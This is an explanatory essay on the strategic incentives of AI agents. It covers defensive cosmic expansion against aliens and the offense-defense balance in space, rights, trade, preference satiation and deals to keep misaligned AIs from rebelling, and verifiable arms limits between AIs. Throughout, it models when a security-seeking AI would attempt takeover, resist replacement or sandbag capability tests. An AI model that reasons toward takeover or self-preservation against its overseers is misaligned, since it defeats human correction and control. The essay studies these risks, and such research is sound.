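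Researchers could build on the game in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), in which agents spend resources on defending themselves and attacking their neighbors, and all of them lose if they exhaust their shared environment. The game would come close to the test described here if researchers gave the agents a goal that a fixed amount of resources can satisfy and added a version with no neighbors.

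## Why might an agent expand into space to guard against aliens it has never met?

An agent whose goal has to last for cosmic time may face rivals that don't exist yet, as well as the nearby ones it can watch. Yudkowsky and Soares mention aliens who turn up millions of years from now, and over such periods even a tiny yearly risk adds up to a large one. By then the aliens might hold thousands of galaxies. An agent with only one planet and one red car could do little against them, so it has a reason to take matter now, while nobody else is using it. Bostrom gave this as one reason to expect that an agent that cares about one small region would still harvest the cosmos.

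In *Eternity in six hours*, a paper on why we see no aliens, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue that a civilization might be content to leave the universe empty but unwilling to let others take galaxies that they could later use against it. It would expect others to reason the same way, and it would know that its own defensive expansion would look like an attack to them. Since taking the universe first requires very few resources, Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that doing so always minimizes the risk. Their argument applies even if no civilization has threatened or detected another. Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, expects any alien civilization to seek survival and resources whatever its final goals, so the agent cannot count on aliens wanting little.

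### What expansion would take

Armstrong and Sandberg ask what humanity would need to start settling every galaxy it could reach. Their probe carries a self-copying machine that weighs 30 grams, including its AI. They think this weight is reasonable because the smallest acorns weigh about a gram and grow into trees, though they also consider a 500-ton version. Machines mine Mercury to build solar collectors around the Sun, which supply the energy. The first collectors power the mining for the next ones, so the work speeds up and consumes the planet in about 31 years. A fixed launcher then accelerates the probes, which need fuel mainly for slowing down.

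| Engine for slowing down | Mass at launch | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tons | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 15 tons | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

With the 500-ton version, collecting the energy would take roughly 900 to 11,400 years, which is still very short on a cosmic scale.

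Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the design. At 99% of light speed, a grain of dust can destroy a probe, so they send 40 to each galaxy to be confident that one arrives. The number needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust. If dangerous grains were ten times as common, the farthest galaxies would need about 700 trillion probes each. Slower probes would cope much better because they can survive larger grains. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes a replication of their energy model whose author thinks Mercury is unlikely to be disassembled, but considers asteroids as another source of material.

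The expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can travel. Ord (2021) explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* that the space between groups of galaxies is expanding ever faster, so light that leaves here today can reach only galaxies now within 16.5 billion light-years, less than 5% of those we can see. Likewise, nothing that happens today beyond that distance can ever affect us. Slower travelers face a tighter limit. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, an attacker who set out today at half the speed of light could reach us only from within about 4 billion light-years.

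In about 150 billion years, nothing will be able to cross from one group of galaxies to the next. Our group consists of the Milky Way and the 54 other galaxies that gravity holds near it. An agent that controlled this group by then would never face an outside enemy again, so its cumulative risk from aliens would stop growing. Defensive expansion against aliens therefore has a natural end. Ord warns that these limits on travel depend on the standard model of cosmology, and that there is some evidence against it. If the expansion of space does not keep accelerating, the limits may not hold.

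### How long until somebody arrives?

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known estimate. It models "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they take, and last until another such civilization displaces them.

The model has three parameters. The first, a power *n*, reflects how many very unlikely steps evolution must complete before a grabby civilization can appear. The chance that one has appeared in a given place by time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ, so with the middle estimate of *n* = 6, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. The second is how common such civilizations are, estimated by assuming that humanity's date is a typical starting date for one. The third is the speed of expansion. If grabby civilizations expanded slowly, we should see huge altered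 regions in the sky, and we see none. If they expand at over half the speed of light, they arrive so soon after their light does that few observers see them coming.

The model is meant to explain why humanity appeared so early. Most stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of about 2,000, so if their planets can host advanced life, most of it should appear long after today. Grabby civilizations would explain our early arrival because they fill the universe and leave no empty space for later civilizations to arise in.

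Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Most of these galaxies are small, so the range is equivalent to about 100 to 30,000 Milky Ways by number of stars. If our descendants expand, they could meet a neighbor in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. In the scenario with *n* = 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, only one civilization in a hundred meets a neighbor within 19 million years.

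If the model is right, an agent whose goal is to keep a car red for 10,000 years can practically ignore aliens. Staying home also delays contact, because in the model an expanding civilization meets its neighbors partway. If it stayed put, its neighbors would take at least twice as long to reach it.

A head start is worth surprisingly little at these distances. Suppose two civilizations are *D* light-years apart, both expand at a fraction *s* of light speed, and one starts Δ years late. Ignoring the expansion of space, the late one gets only this far before they meet:

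(*D* − *s*Δ) / 2

If two rivals are a billion light-years apart (*D*) and expand at half the speed of light (*s*), each reaches 500 million light-years when they start together. If one starts a billion years late, it reaches only 250 million light-years, and its rival gets 27 times as much volume. A delay of 1,000 years reduces its reach by only 250 light-years out of 500 million.

Several of the model's assumptions are open to dispute. In Olson's earlier model (*On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, 2015), humanity appears only slightly early even if nobody ever expands, so there is less to explain. Humanity appears much earlier in Hanson and colleagues' model because they use the power law and let planets around small, long-lived stars host advanced life. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg says he is fond of the grabby aliens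 theory but notes that those planets might be less habitable than they look. He also thinks the theory has a big unsolved problem because it doesn't explain why we find ourselves living before contact and not in the vast civilization that might follow it.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes the assumption that expansion is visible. An infrared survey found no galaxy obviously glowing with a civilization's waste heat, but machines could spread without producing such a glow. Armstrong and Sandberg likewise think that colonizing the universe discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly. An agent with a bounded goal might well expand this way, since it wants other galaxies mainly to keep rivals out. An empty-looking sky is therefore stronger evidence against greedy expanders than against defensive ones.

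### Suspicion at a distance

Distance makes the security dilemma harder to escape. If a civilization is 1,000 light-years away, we see it as it was 1,000 years ago, and an answer to any question takes 2,000 years. In Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, expanding from a small mine on Mercury to a full set of solar collectors takes only a few decades. An observer can't assume that a civilization is still as weak as it looks, so it has to judge its neighbor by what it could have become. Inspectors would take even longer than messages to arrive, and their ships might look like weapons.

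The delay also makes preventive attack less attractive. If an agent attacked a young civilization 1,000 light-years away, its target would be at least 2,000 years older when the attack arrived than it looked when the agent decided to strike. By then the civilization might have spread to other stars and be able to retaliate.

Some people conclude that the safest policy is to hide, and to destroy any other civilization as soon as one finds it. This is called the "dark forest" idea, after a novel by Liu Cixin that compares civilizations to hunters in a forest. Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* describes a version of it as one possible reason we haven't detected aliens. In this version, aggressive species may have destroyed some of the others, and the rest are hiding.

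In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) make a more limited claim, based on an influential philosophical view that words get their meaning from how speakers use them in context. People can learn an unknown language by interacting with its speakers, but two civilizations exchanging signals between stars share no context, so they can't reassure each other. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis argue that fear may then push both into a Hobbesian trap, in which each picks the option that is safer when it can't predict the other, and they may destroy each other as a result. They conclude that spreading the location of an alien civilization would be very dangerous.

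Unlike the dark forest, this trap is an assurance game, so the result depends on how much each side suspects the other. For illustration, suppose peace is worth 1, destroying a peaceful neighbor 0.95, an exchange of attacks 0.15, and falling victim to an attack 0. Waiting is then the better choice only if the neighbor is more than 75% likely to wait too, and it is hard to be that confident about strangers whose messages nobody can read.

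Third parties could deter an attack. In *Saved by the Dark Forest* (2024), Jebari and Asker argue that finding one civilization nearby would suggest that there are many others we haven't seen. If there are, something may be preventing them from attacking one another, possibly a fear of witnesses. In the example above, a 20% chance that somebody sees an attack and destroys the attacker would lower the confidence needed for waiting from 75% to 33%. The argument depends on what the unseen civilizations are like, since witnesses who welcomed the attack would not deter it.

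*SETI From the Perspective of Intercivilizational Politics* raises two further problems with deducing what aliens must do. We can't say what is rational for them without knowing how much risk they will accept, and a civilization is unlikely to act as a single decision-maker. An AI with one goal throughout would fit the assumption of a single decision-maker better than humanity does, but it would still have to guess whether its rival was one agent or many.

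An agent may not be able to hide from aliens. Plants have covered much of Earth for hundreds of millions of years, and a sufficiently advanced observer in a nearby galaxy could see them. No one has attacked Earth, which is some evidence that no such observer wants to destroy all life. This evidence is limited because no one would be here to consider it if an attack had succeeded.

### Does distance favor attack or defense?

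*Colder War*, an essay on nuclear strategy, lists the conditions that made a first strike tempting early in the Cold War. An attacker could hit many places at once with devastating weapons, and the victim could not block them and had too little warning to retaliate. An advanced attacker might meet all of these conditions against a civilization on one planet, but probably not against one spread over a galaxy.

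The most detailed comparison is *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025) by Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who is not a physicist and warns that some specifics may be wrong. Millidge imagines a war between two equally advanced civilizations, one in the Milky Way and one in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away. Each controls all the energy of its galaxy.

Lasers are the most frightening weapon. Powered by collectors around many stars and fired together, they could deliver 10³⁵ watts to a spot a few hundred kilometers wide, enough to break up Earth in about a thousandth of a second. (Millidge's text gives 10 microseconds, which is inconsistent with its own figures.) No warning could arrive before the beam, because nothing travels faster than light. But the attacker has to aim using information that will be 5 million years old when the beam arrives. A space habitat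 that changed its speed by one kilometer per second at the start of that period could be about 17 light-years from its expected position.

Fast projectiles can steer toward a moving target, but they are slower than light. At 90% of light speed, one launched from Andromeda would arrive over 250,000 years after the light from its launch. The defender can make it miss with a small push, which takes far less energy than the attacker used to launch it. Invasion ships are even worse for the attacker, because they have to slow down, and their exhaust would point at the defenders for thousands of years.

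Millidge concludes that defense has a strong advantage between galaxies that have prepared for war, but only a small one between neighboring stars. If the habitat in the example were 10 light-years from its attacker, it could have drifted a distance of only about four times that between Earth and the Sun. Sandberg also thinks scale matters. War looks dangerous in Earth orbit, where everything is close together, and unlikely on the largest scales, where everything is drifting apart. Both analyses are informed speculation, and Millidge sets aside hacking, espionage and alliances, which could matter more than lasers.

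Observers could see much of what a rival built but not what it was for. An intergalactic laser, for example, needs much the same equipment as a system for sending power around one's own galaxy. This situation matches the one of Jervis's four worlds in which defense has the advantage but looks like offense.

If defense has the advantage, an agent has less reason to expand for protection, because it can defend itself with few resources. But whoever settles a galaxy first will also probably keep it. Wiblin, in *War in space*, expects the result to be a stable patchwork of civilizations, each holding what it reached first. A greedy agent would therefore want to expand quickly. An agent with a bounded goal would care mainly about whether it could defend its home, which depends partly on the size of its rival. Millidge considers two equal sides, while some of the civilizations Hanson and colleagues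 describe would be thousands of times larger than the Milky Way.

In Millidge's account, defense has the advantage because the defender scatters billions of habitats on unpredictable paths and can survive losing many of them. The red-car agent can't scatter a single car. It could move the car around in a fast ship if its goal allows that, but an agent that had to protect a fixed place would be guarding an easy target. Millidge estimates that shielding such a target might take several stars' worth of matter. For this agent, preventing any attacker from arising could look easier than surviving an attack, which makes early expansion more tempting.

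### Colonies can become rivals

Expansion creates its own dangers. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued in *Dark Skies* (2020) that large-scale settlement of space would make catastrophe more likely. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that settlers would diverge into groups with different bodies and beliefs, that these groups would come to fear one another, and that they would be too far apart for any government to keep the peace. If they are right, an agent that expands to guard against hypothetical aliens may create rivals by doing so.

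Copies of an AI might diverge less than human settlers, but there would be many of them. Suppose an agent sends probes to the 116 million galaxies within reach at half the speed of light, and each colony has a one-in-a-million chance of ending up with a hostile goal. The agent should expect about 116 hostile galaxies. To expect fewer than one, it would need an error rate below one in 116 million. Bostrom notes that a singleton unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that could threaten it, and self-copying probes seem a good example.

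Armstrong and Sandberg are more optimistic that colonies would keep their original goals. In their plan, probes fly directly to distant galaxies, so no more than about two generations separate any colony from home, which leaves little opportunity for goals to change through copying. Earlier writers imagined settlers spreading from star to star over thousands of generations, in which the fastest and greediest could outcompete the rest. Even under Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, a colony could still change its goals during the billions of years after it arrived.

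An agent might also expand because it fears its own people. If a dissident group launched probes at close to light speed toward the edge of the reachable universe, nobody could catch them. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a ruling group might send "police probes" everywhere first, even if it had no other use for the galaxies. This would protect the rulers only if the police stayed loyal.

### Absent, unreachable, dominant or peaceful

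Whether expansion makes an agent safer depends on which aliens exist, if any. If there are none, expansion only adds the risk of hostile colonies. The agent can't rule out aliens, because a quiet civilization is hard to see, but expanding to guard against them still carries that risk. Aliens beyond the cosmic horizon, or so rare that they can't arrive before the groups of galaxies separate, are no threat and give no reason to expand.

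If a much older civilization already controls the region, expansion comes too late to guard against it. Armstrong and Sandberg consider the possibility that its probes are already here, with instructions to stop newcomers from building their own. Launching probes would then be likely to provoke it. Peaceful aliens might also be alarmed if they saw the agent taking galaxies in every direction.

Expansion helps mainly against aliens who are hostile, able to reach us, and not yet much stronger. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 5% chance that such aliens exist, and that expanding would cut its risk of losing to them, if they do exist, from 50% to 20%. Expansion then lowers its overall risk by 1.5 percentage points. If expansion also brings a 2% chance of a fatal war with a colony or with aliens it provoked, the agent would be safer staying home. Nobody can measure these probabilities, but low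 launch costs alone don't justify expansion, because its main dangers may come long after the launch.

### A planet at the starting point

Earth would be hard to defend against an advanced civilization because astronomers anywhere could predict its orbit far into the future. Wiblin suggests putting backups of our civilization on unpredictable paths around the Sun, but thinks an attack in the next thousand years is very unlikely because none has come in the past billion. If the danger had been constant throughout, it would be roughly one in a million per thousand years.

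An AI that feared aliens might be a more immediate danger to people than the aliens are. But its plan would require little from Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors use less than 0.1% of the mass of the planets, and Mercury can supply it. Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so leaving a gap in the collectors to let that light through would lengthen the six hours by about ten microseconds. Waiting 1,000 years for people to agree would also have almost no effect on where the AI's territory eventually met that of distant aliens. The AI would still need a reason to leave the gap and wait.

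Rivals on Earth give an AI far more reason to hurry than distant aliens do. If two AI systems sent equally fast probes from the same solar system, the one that launched a day earlier would reach every galaxy first. An AI that expected another to be built nearby could therefore have an urgent reason to launch, even if it thought the nearest aliens were a billion light-years away.

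## Could trade, rights or satisfied wants keep humans and AIs at peace?

An AI that fears its operators might still leave them alone if it had enough to lose from a fight. Several researchers propose giving AI systems that incentive by granting them legal rights, satisfying some of their wants, or paying them to cooperate. These proposals could work even if nobody learns how to make an AI's goals match our own.

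Threats of punishment probably wouldn't be enough to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI in the state of nature already expects its owner to delete or retrain it, so a court has nothing worse to threaten it with.

### A bare right to exist

An obvious remedy is a right not to be deleted or have one's goals rewritten. The owner could still put the AI to work around the clock, but would face a legal penalty for destroying it. Salib and Goldstein model this by changing the payoffs:

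| | Humans exploit the AI | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI obeys** | AI 1,500, humans 3,500 | 3,000 each |

In the only equilibrium now, humans exploit the AI and the AI obeys, which is better for both than war. But if humans left the AI alone instead, its best response would be to attack them.

The peace is also fragile. The AI obeys only if it gets more than 1,000, and humans exploit it only if they keep more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met because the two sides have 5,000 to divide. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no division could meet both conditions.

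The main difficulty is that humans have a lasting reason to take the right back, because whatever it gives the AI comes out of their share. That reason gets stronger if they expect the AI to overtake them. An AI that foresees repeal therefore has reason to attack first. The right would also do little for the red-car AI, since it protects the AI but not the car. The owner could keep the AI fully occupied with other work while the paint faded.

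### Many small trades

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs three private law rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, to own property, and to sue over harm (tort rights). A contract forbidding war would be unenforceable, because a side that broke it by destroying the other would leave nobody to sue it and perhaps no court. But courts could enforce ordinary bargains, such as trading a vaccine design for computing time. Property rights would let the AI keep what it earned, and tort rights would stop customers from threatening to destroy the AI to get a better deal.

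Trade makes both sides richer, unlike a bare right to exist. In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side, while a successful one-sided attack is worth 5,000 and ends the game. Each side earns 5,001 from 1,667 trades, so neither does better by attacking a partner that will keep trading that long.

This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, so each side needs some confidence in the other. If trade would bring a total of *T* and the other side will choose trade with probability *q*, trading is the better choice when

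*q* > 1,000 / (*T* − 4,000)

| Number of trades | Total value to each side | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 4% |

At 1,667 trades, then, peace is barely possible. It becomes robust only if both sides expect thousands more.

The model makes peace look easier to keep than it would be, because it gives an attacker a total of 5,000 whenever it attacks, as if the attack wiped out its earlier earnings. A real attacker would keep the vaccines or computers it had already bought, so its decision would depend only on the trades still to come. To prefer peace, it would have to expect more than 1,667 further trades at every point. If both sides knew when trade would end, they would also have reason to attack early, as several of Chupilkin's language models reasoned in games of known length. Salib and Goldstein,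 however, assume that trade has no fixed end.

They also leave out discounting, and suggest that including it would only increase the number of trades needed. But if the discount rate is high enough, no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth a fraction *γ* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *γ*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *γ* is above 0.9994. A side that discounts by more than 0.06% per trade would therefore never find peace more valuable than a successful attack. That limit is equivalent to about 20% a year if trades are daily, but only 0.06% a year if they are yearly. A small chance after each trade that the AI will stop needing humans has the same effect as discounting.

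Decent evidence suggests that trade discourages violence among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence may not apply to AIs, because none of these trading partners could copy themselves or double their abilities within months.

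### How long would an AI need human workers?

Trade can last only while humans have something to sell. At first they may be better than AIs at some jobs, such as delicate manual work. Salib and Goldstein expect that advantage to run out eventually, though perhaps later than many people think.

Trade could continue even if AIs could do people's jobs better, because of comparative advantage, which depends on what each side gives up to do a job. Suppose a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, faster than any accountant. She would give up $500 of legal work to do them, so she gains by paying an accountant $300. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, to save its chips for more valuable work.

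Whether trade could keep the peace depends on what the AI is short of. People don't need AI chips to live, but they do need energy. If energy were the AI's main constraint, it would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve than to trade. Salib and Goldstein don't say when humans would stop being useful to AIs, but they think trade could continue after AIs surpass us at every task, possibly indefinitely. They also note that a very capable AI might solve an energy shortage by helping to build fusion reactors.

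One proposed example of lasting trade is an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. Since there are infinitely many, it always has a better use for its chips than server maintenance, so it gains by paying humans to do that work. An AI that wants one red car has little use for spare chips once it has arranged for the car's paint and upkeep, so paying humans saves it almost nothing. If it keeps trading, that may be because it still feels unsafe, and then it will want to buy backup sites, power plants and computers, so the trade that was supposed to keep the peace would supply what alarms humans.

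### When property becomes protection

Salib and Goldstein take seriously the worry that rights could make an AI rich enough to overpower humans, but answer that in their model a moderately powerful AI without rights attacks anyway, so rights at worst delay the conflict. Delay could still be disastrous if humans might have won the early war but would have no chance in the later one.

Their answer also assumes that war is the default. If humans and the AI are already in an assurance game, they might have stayed at peace without any new rights. In that case, letting the AI grow rich could make humans nervous enough to attack.

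As a safeguard, Salib and Goldstein propose attaching duties to the rights. An AI could lose money or the right to trade if it improved itself without human oversight, or bought weapons or political influence. It might also have to report how it used its computing power. Because many violations would do no immediate harm, they would base penalties on how much a violation helped the AI become ungovernable. They would also not give AIs a general right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep secrets.

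These limits make sense for human safety, but they rule out much of what an AI seeking security would want, such as spare copies of itself and stronger software. It would have to rely on human courts for protection instead.

Another suggestion is a system that could cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, which would hurt AIs much more than people. AIs would then gain less from attacking humans, but a security-seeking AI might see the system as another way for humans to shut it down.

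Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, as soon as AIs can make good use of them. Humans could take a weak AI's work without paying, so choosing to pay would be a costly signal that humans mean to cooperate.

### Feeding the AI's appetites

A smaller step would be to give an AI the things it wants that are easy to provide. In 2026, Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* set out how a developer might do this. For example, if training left an AI craving high scores from an automated grader, the developer could grant those scores without letting them influence the model that the public uses. The idea is that satisfying the craving could keep it harmless, just as people with enough to eat aren't driven to steal by hunger.

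To find out what would satisfy the AI, the developer picks a typical task and decides on a neutral outcome, such as no payment. It then offers the AI a choice:

- a guaranteed reward, perhaps with a small bonus for good work
- a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing the AI wants most, and otherwise the neutral outcome

The developer adjusts the guaranteed reward until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two options. The developer honors every choice the AI makes, because fake offers would teach the AI not to believe it, and repeats the test on many kinds of task. After that, the developer gives the AI the reward for as long as it doesn't catch the AI undermining its control.

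The 99% is the satiation level, or how close the reward comes to giving the AI everything it wants. An AI with only cheap wants should refrain from a takeover while

chance of success < satiation level × trust that the developer will pay

If the AI is 90% sure of payment, the right-hand side is 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89, so it would attempt a takeover only if it thought its chance of success was above 89%. If it is 50% sure of payment, the threshold drops to about 50%.

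Redwood Research describes a two-run trial with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each run gave the model a history question and a choice between a sure $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for a good answer, and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model chose the donation in one run and declined to choose in the other. Both times it said it didn't think it had wants of this kind. Its choice of the donation revealed little, because a design error in that run made the donation at least as good as the gamble. In the other run, the model's summarized reasoning suggested that it regarded such wants as something to disown, and an AI that did have them might deny them for the same reason.

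Redwood Research discusses other weaknesses of the proposal. Well-fed citizens who hate their government have more energy for rebellion, and an AI with a hidden ambition might likewise turn its full attention to that ambition once its easily satisfied wants were met. An AI might overestimate its chance of winning. A satisfied AI might also work less hard, although developers could test for this and perhaps correct it through training.

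The desire for security is especially hard to satisfy this way, because the procedure assumes that developers can satisfy the AI separately on each task. If an AI wants its developer to store it permanently, the developer either stores it or doesn't, and can't honestly test different offers. In such cases, Redwood Research suggests relying on the AI's own statements or on hypothetical questions, which are weaker evidence than real choices. It also considers wants that depend on distant events or the far future hard to satisfy, because developers can't control those.

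Trust also has to last as long as the goal does. Suppose the AI must receive its reward every year to keep its car safe, expects a 1% chance each year that payments will stop for good, and believes a successful takeover would end all danger to the car. If the car must stay safe for 10 years, the AI would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above about 90%. For 100 years that threshold falls to 36%, and for 1,000 years it is close to zero.

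### Explicit deals

Developers could also bargain openly with AIs. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes agreements with AIs that are misaligned (they have goals their developers didn't intend) but too weak to have a good chance of taking over. Later, stronger AIs with different goals may threaten such an AI as much as they threaten humans, so both sides could gain from a deal.

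Humans could trade with an AI for evidence that it is misaligned, for help with safety research, or for a promise not to rebel. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* rates the evidence as the most promising of these, because humans can check it at once. They can usually confirm only later that an AI has kept a promise not to rebel. But evidence of its own misalignment is also the most dangerous thing for a security-seeking AI to offer, because it shows its operators that they have a reason to replace it.

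The price depends heavily on the AI's attitude to risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers an AI that values resources in direct proportion to their amount and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. Its developers would have to offer more than half the universe. The paper therefore recommends training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before, with a utility function such as

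*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*)

where *w* is wealth in dollars. Nearly all the utility comes from the first few hundred dollars. If this AI gives a rebellion a 50% chance of success and thinks it 51% likely that humans will pay, about $394 is enough to keep it loyal, or roughly 10 cents a day. At 90% trust, $81 would do. But if payment seems less likely than a successful rebellion, no sum is enough.

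Payments this small would add little to the AI's power. The paper compares them to expensive wine that a dictator gives to generals who already command troops. The payments avoid much of the problem with property rights, which could let an AI keep growing richer.

Trading for peace with an AI that has a bounded goal may be hard, even though it too has little use for great wealth. If it seeks security, it will settle only for enough to make it safe. If it needs a $10,000 fence, $394 is useless to it. If its safety depends on being as strong as the humans around it, the amount it needs rises whenever they get stronger.

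*Risk-Averse AIs* considers whether a cautious AI might take over to prevent a catastrophe. It argues that such an AI would care almost as much about softening a catastrophe, which it could use its wages to do, as about preventing one. That is plausible for an AI that likes paperclips, because a few are much better than none, but less plausible for an AI that guards one irreplaceable car, because nothing it could buy would make up for losing the car.

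### Why should an AI believe us?

People often lie to AIs for good reasons. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* notes that they do so routinely when testing how models behave. Developers also control much of what an AI sees, so it is poorly placed to check what they tell it, as Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out. An AI offered a large payment for admitting to misalignment may suspect that the whole situation is made up.

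Even an honest company may promise more than it can deliver, because it has no authority to commit future governments or humanity as a whole, as *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* acknowledges. One reader of that essay expects governments that take AI risk seriously to be very hostile to private negotiations with systems known to be misaligned. Legal rights would involve the state, but an AI might doubt that human judges would be impartial or that voters would let it keep its wealth. Salib and Goldstein reply that foreign companies and immigrants keep their property in many countries though they cannot vote. Governments rarely tax them into ruin, because that would destroy the benefits of dealing with them.

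Developers could build trust by paying small sums for years, reserving a channel in which they never lie, and setting up a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet AIs' reasonable requests. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes deals in which an AI agrees to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and humans pay it later, after checking that it complied and would spend the money acceptably. A fixed term makes the AI's promise easier to keep, but an AI that fears deletion cares most about the years after the term. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favors deals that both sides can complete soon, because they need less trust. Such deals suit an AI that wants a reward now better than one that wants to be safe indefinitely.

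### When the AI no longer needs a deal

All of these arrangements weaken as the AI gets stronger. Under Redwood Research's condition, a 99% satiation level can't hold back an AI that is more than 99% sure of winning, because trust can't exceed 100%. Redwood accepts that satisfying wants won't control AIs vastly more powerful than humanity. Salib and Goldstein think rights would make no difference to an AI that could defeat humans with almost no loss to itself and had nothing to gain from trade.

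Redwood Research prefers satisfying AI wants that take few resources to granting AIs legal rights, partly because this wouldn't give ambitious AIs a right to outcompete humans in the economy. With that right, an AI could gain control of most resources without breaking a contract or using violence.

Rapid AI progress would leave little time for any deal to work. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes a case in which developers can fully control one version of an AI, and so have no need to bargain with it, but the next version is already too powerful to win over with a deal.

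Supporters hope to use the interim to get weaker AIs to help make later ones safe. A security-seeking AI would have a particular reason to hesitate, because if it succeeded, humans would have a trustworthy successor and would no longer need the AI they had promised to protect. *Risk-Averse AIs* recognizes that AIs might doubt they would ever be paid for this work, and relies on them accepting fairly poor odds of being paid because the alternative is a risky rebellion. Those odds may be enough for an AI that wants a few hundred dollars, but they may not be for one that wants to keep guarding its car, since it would be helping to build its own replacement.

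## Could AI agents verify a limit on each other's arms?

An AI that doubts another AI's promises might still accept an arms limit that it can check. Suppose one AI guards a red car, another guards a blue bicycle, and each spends half its resources on arms to defend against the other. If both disarmed, both could be about as safe as before and use those resources against other dangers. But each might be safer still if it secretly kept a few weapons while the other disarmed.

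States have rarely escaped this problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put the cost of the world's armed forces in 2016 at about 2.2% of world output. They think fear of cheating can't fully explain why arms control is rare, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in.

### What would a treaty limit?

A limit helps only if it covers something that makes an agent dangerous and that outsiders can measure.

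| Limit on | What inspectors would check | How an agent could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chip factories, data centers and their electricity use | Hide chips or write more efficient software |
| Energy | Power plants, fuel and waste heat | Do more with the same energy |
| Copies | Every computer and storage device | Keep one copy switched off in a drawer |
| Weapons | Arsenals, and factories that could fill them | Keep civilian machines that it can convert quickly |
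| Capability | Results on tests | Do badly on purpose, or improve in ways the tests miss |

Large physical objects are the easiest to limit. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to control than equally powerful cyber weapons, because warships are big and easy to tell apart from civilian equipment. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, note that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states don't want to give up the civilian ones. Likewise, an AI that looks after a car might do that job worse if it gave up computing power.

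Besides counting an agent's holdings, inspectors could read its code or try to establish its goals. Proof of its goals would be the hardest to get but the most useful, since two agents that each knew the other wanted only safety would hardly need a treaty. But limits on holdings restrain a greedy agent even if nobody has recognized it as greedy.

### How reliable does the checking have to be?

Breakout time is the time a cheater needs to turn a broken agreement into a decisive advantage. For the other side to be safe, it has to notice the violation and respond before then:

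detection time + response time < breakout time

If breakout takes 90 days and an effective response takes 30, inspectors have 60 days to notice. If each inspection has an even chance of finding the violation, two monthly inspections would catch 75% of cheaters in time, and eight weekly ones would catch 99.6%. If better factories cut breakout time to 35 days, inspectors would have only 5 days, and weekly inspections would catch about a third of cheaters.

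Cheating also has to be a bad bet. Let *G* be what an agent gains by cheating if nobody catches it, *L* what it loses if somebody does, and *q* the chance of being caught. On average, cheating doesn't pay if

*q* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If cheating gains 10 and being caught costs 40, the chance of being caught must exceed 20%.

For an agent that only wants to keep its car red, *G* and *L* are changes in the car's chance of survival. Suppose the car has a 99% chance under the treaty, 99.9% if the agent cheats successfully, and 50% if it gets caught. A 2% chance of detection is enough to deter the agent. If the car has only a 60% chance under the treaty, and successful cheating would raise that to 95%, the chance of detection has to be at least 78%. A treaty is therefore much easier to police when its members feel safe under it.

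The two tests are connected, because a victim can punish a cheater only if it survives. If a cheater would have total control after 90 days, catching it on day 91 would be too late to punish it.

How much verification can achieve also depends on what the parties want. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either race to build superintelligence, at an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. If both consider a catastrophe bad enough, each will pause even if it is unsure the other will. In a second case, an assurance game, each prefers to pause only if the other does, so verification could be decisive. In a third case, usually when the two are nearly level, each fears losing the race more than it fears catastrophe. Both then race, and inspectors would achieve little unless a treaty also punished racing. In a fourth case, the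 leader pauses and the weaker state races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues mention the lack of ways to verify AI agreements as a practical obstacle to any pause.

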